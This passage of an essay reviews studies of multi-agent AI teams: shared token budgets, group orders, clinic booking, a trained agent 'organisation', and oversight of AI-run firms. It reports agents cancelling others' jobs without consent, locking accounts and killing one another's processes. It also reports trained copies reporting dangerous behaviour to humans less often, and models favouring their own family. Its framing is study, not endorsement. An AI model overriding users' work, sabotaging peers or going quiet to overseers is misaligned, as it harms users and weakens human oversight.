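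In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone completed work worth 64% of the best possible total. Teams of agents that could communicate reached 30%, and teams that could not reached 7%. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the three figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Larger teams were often less active. As teams of Sonnet agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, so the larger team had fewer active members on average (1.6 instead of 2.6). Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba instead interfered with each other, cancelling or shrinking one another's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, probably because at least one agent was setting priorities, though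 the users whose jobs were cancelled may have been dissatisfied.

Opus agents never did this. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight even outperformed the single agent. So the teams' main weakness was that no agent had taken charge of the budget, which a lead agent can fix without any change to the other agents.

In a second set of scenarios, agents arranged a shared meal or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had the message in its working memory only 47 to 67% of the time, because it often ordered before the message arrived there.

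Blocking orders until the agent had read all its messages helped prevent it from acting too soon, which faster or more exact communication would not do. With this rule in the software, Opus honoured the request in 73% of the runs it had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without it.

Agents at a simulated clinic had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients, with a separate agent for each patient. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of Opus agents succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 85% for a single agent. Missing information explains only part of the gap, because for 80% of the patients the Opus teams failed, some agent had every relevant fact by the end. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine patient. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus teams did better when they couldn't message one another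 (81% against 70%), since they could still read the shared patient notes.

Clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus teams' success rate to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. But only the teams received these instructions, which might have helped the single agent too. The study also deliberately used situations in which users' wishes conflicted. It relied on AI judges to decide whether an agent had consented or made something up, and didn't check their verdicts against human judgments.

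*Worse Together* is therefore a poor test of a company in which every copy has the same goal. It is more relevant when departments have different targets, because the copies in sales and those in engineering are then in much the same position as agents with different users.

Anthropic produced a sharper conflict by giving three copies of the same model incompatible orders. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. According to 虎嗅网, agents in such conflicts locked accounts and stopped one another's processes before identifying the cause of the problem. Better technical skill made this worse because the agents could act more forcefully.

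Putting one agent in charge avoids these conflicts, but a single agent has limits too. The single Opus agent still missed more than a third of the possible value in the token budget. *Org-Agent* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, and found that an ordinary agent's score for arranging meetings fell by 4.58 points with each extra user. A system built to serve groups reduced that loss to 1.67 points.

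### Copies that share a goal

Copies seem to cooperate well on a common goal when the work divides easily. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 programs. According to 虎嗅网, the team found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's finds were outside the core folders that the separate agents had to search. Within those folders, both groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the team added a lot by deciding for itself where to look.

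The closest experiment to an automated firm comes from the company General Reasoning. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to work as a small organisation, with a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists. They rewarded every copy for the group's result, without measuring what each had contributed, and this was enough to teach the group useful teamwork. With eight specialists, the trained model scored 39.0% on a set of hard mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for one agent.

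Across the benchmarks, a single agent given as many tokens as the organisation achieved about four-fifths of the gain. The organisation's main advantage was again speed. The researchers calculated that it reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

The copies had identical abilities and a shared reward, but they still had to read messages and divide work. As they improved during training, they organised themselves more like a human company, spending more computing power on communication and developing layers of management. In software projects, lead roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The model is well behind the best available, and nine agents are a very small firm, so a larger or more capable group might organise itself differently.

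A shared goal can create a different problem for the people who own the firm. In two of three test scenarios, Zarov and colleagues found that agents reported dangerous behaviour to humans less often as training went on, although they almost always refused to take part. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded agents for reporting to people outside the group, but they did not test that explanation.

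Patel expects a similar gap between managers and shareholders. AI managers would know everything that happened in the firm, while shareholders would know no more than they do today. Owners could assign other copies to inspect the managers, but those copies might be too sympathetic. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for members of their own model family than for other models. Inspectors from a competing company's model might be stricter and would be less likely to share the managers' blind spots. Patel relies on profits and losses to keep the firm in touch with reality, but owners see those only after the managers have acted.
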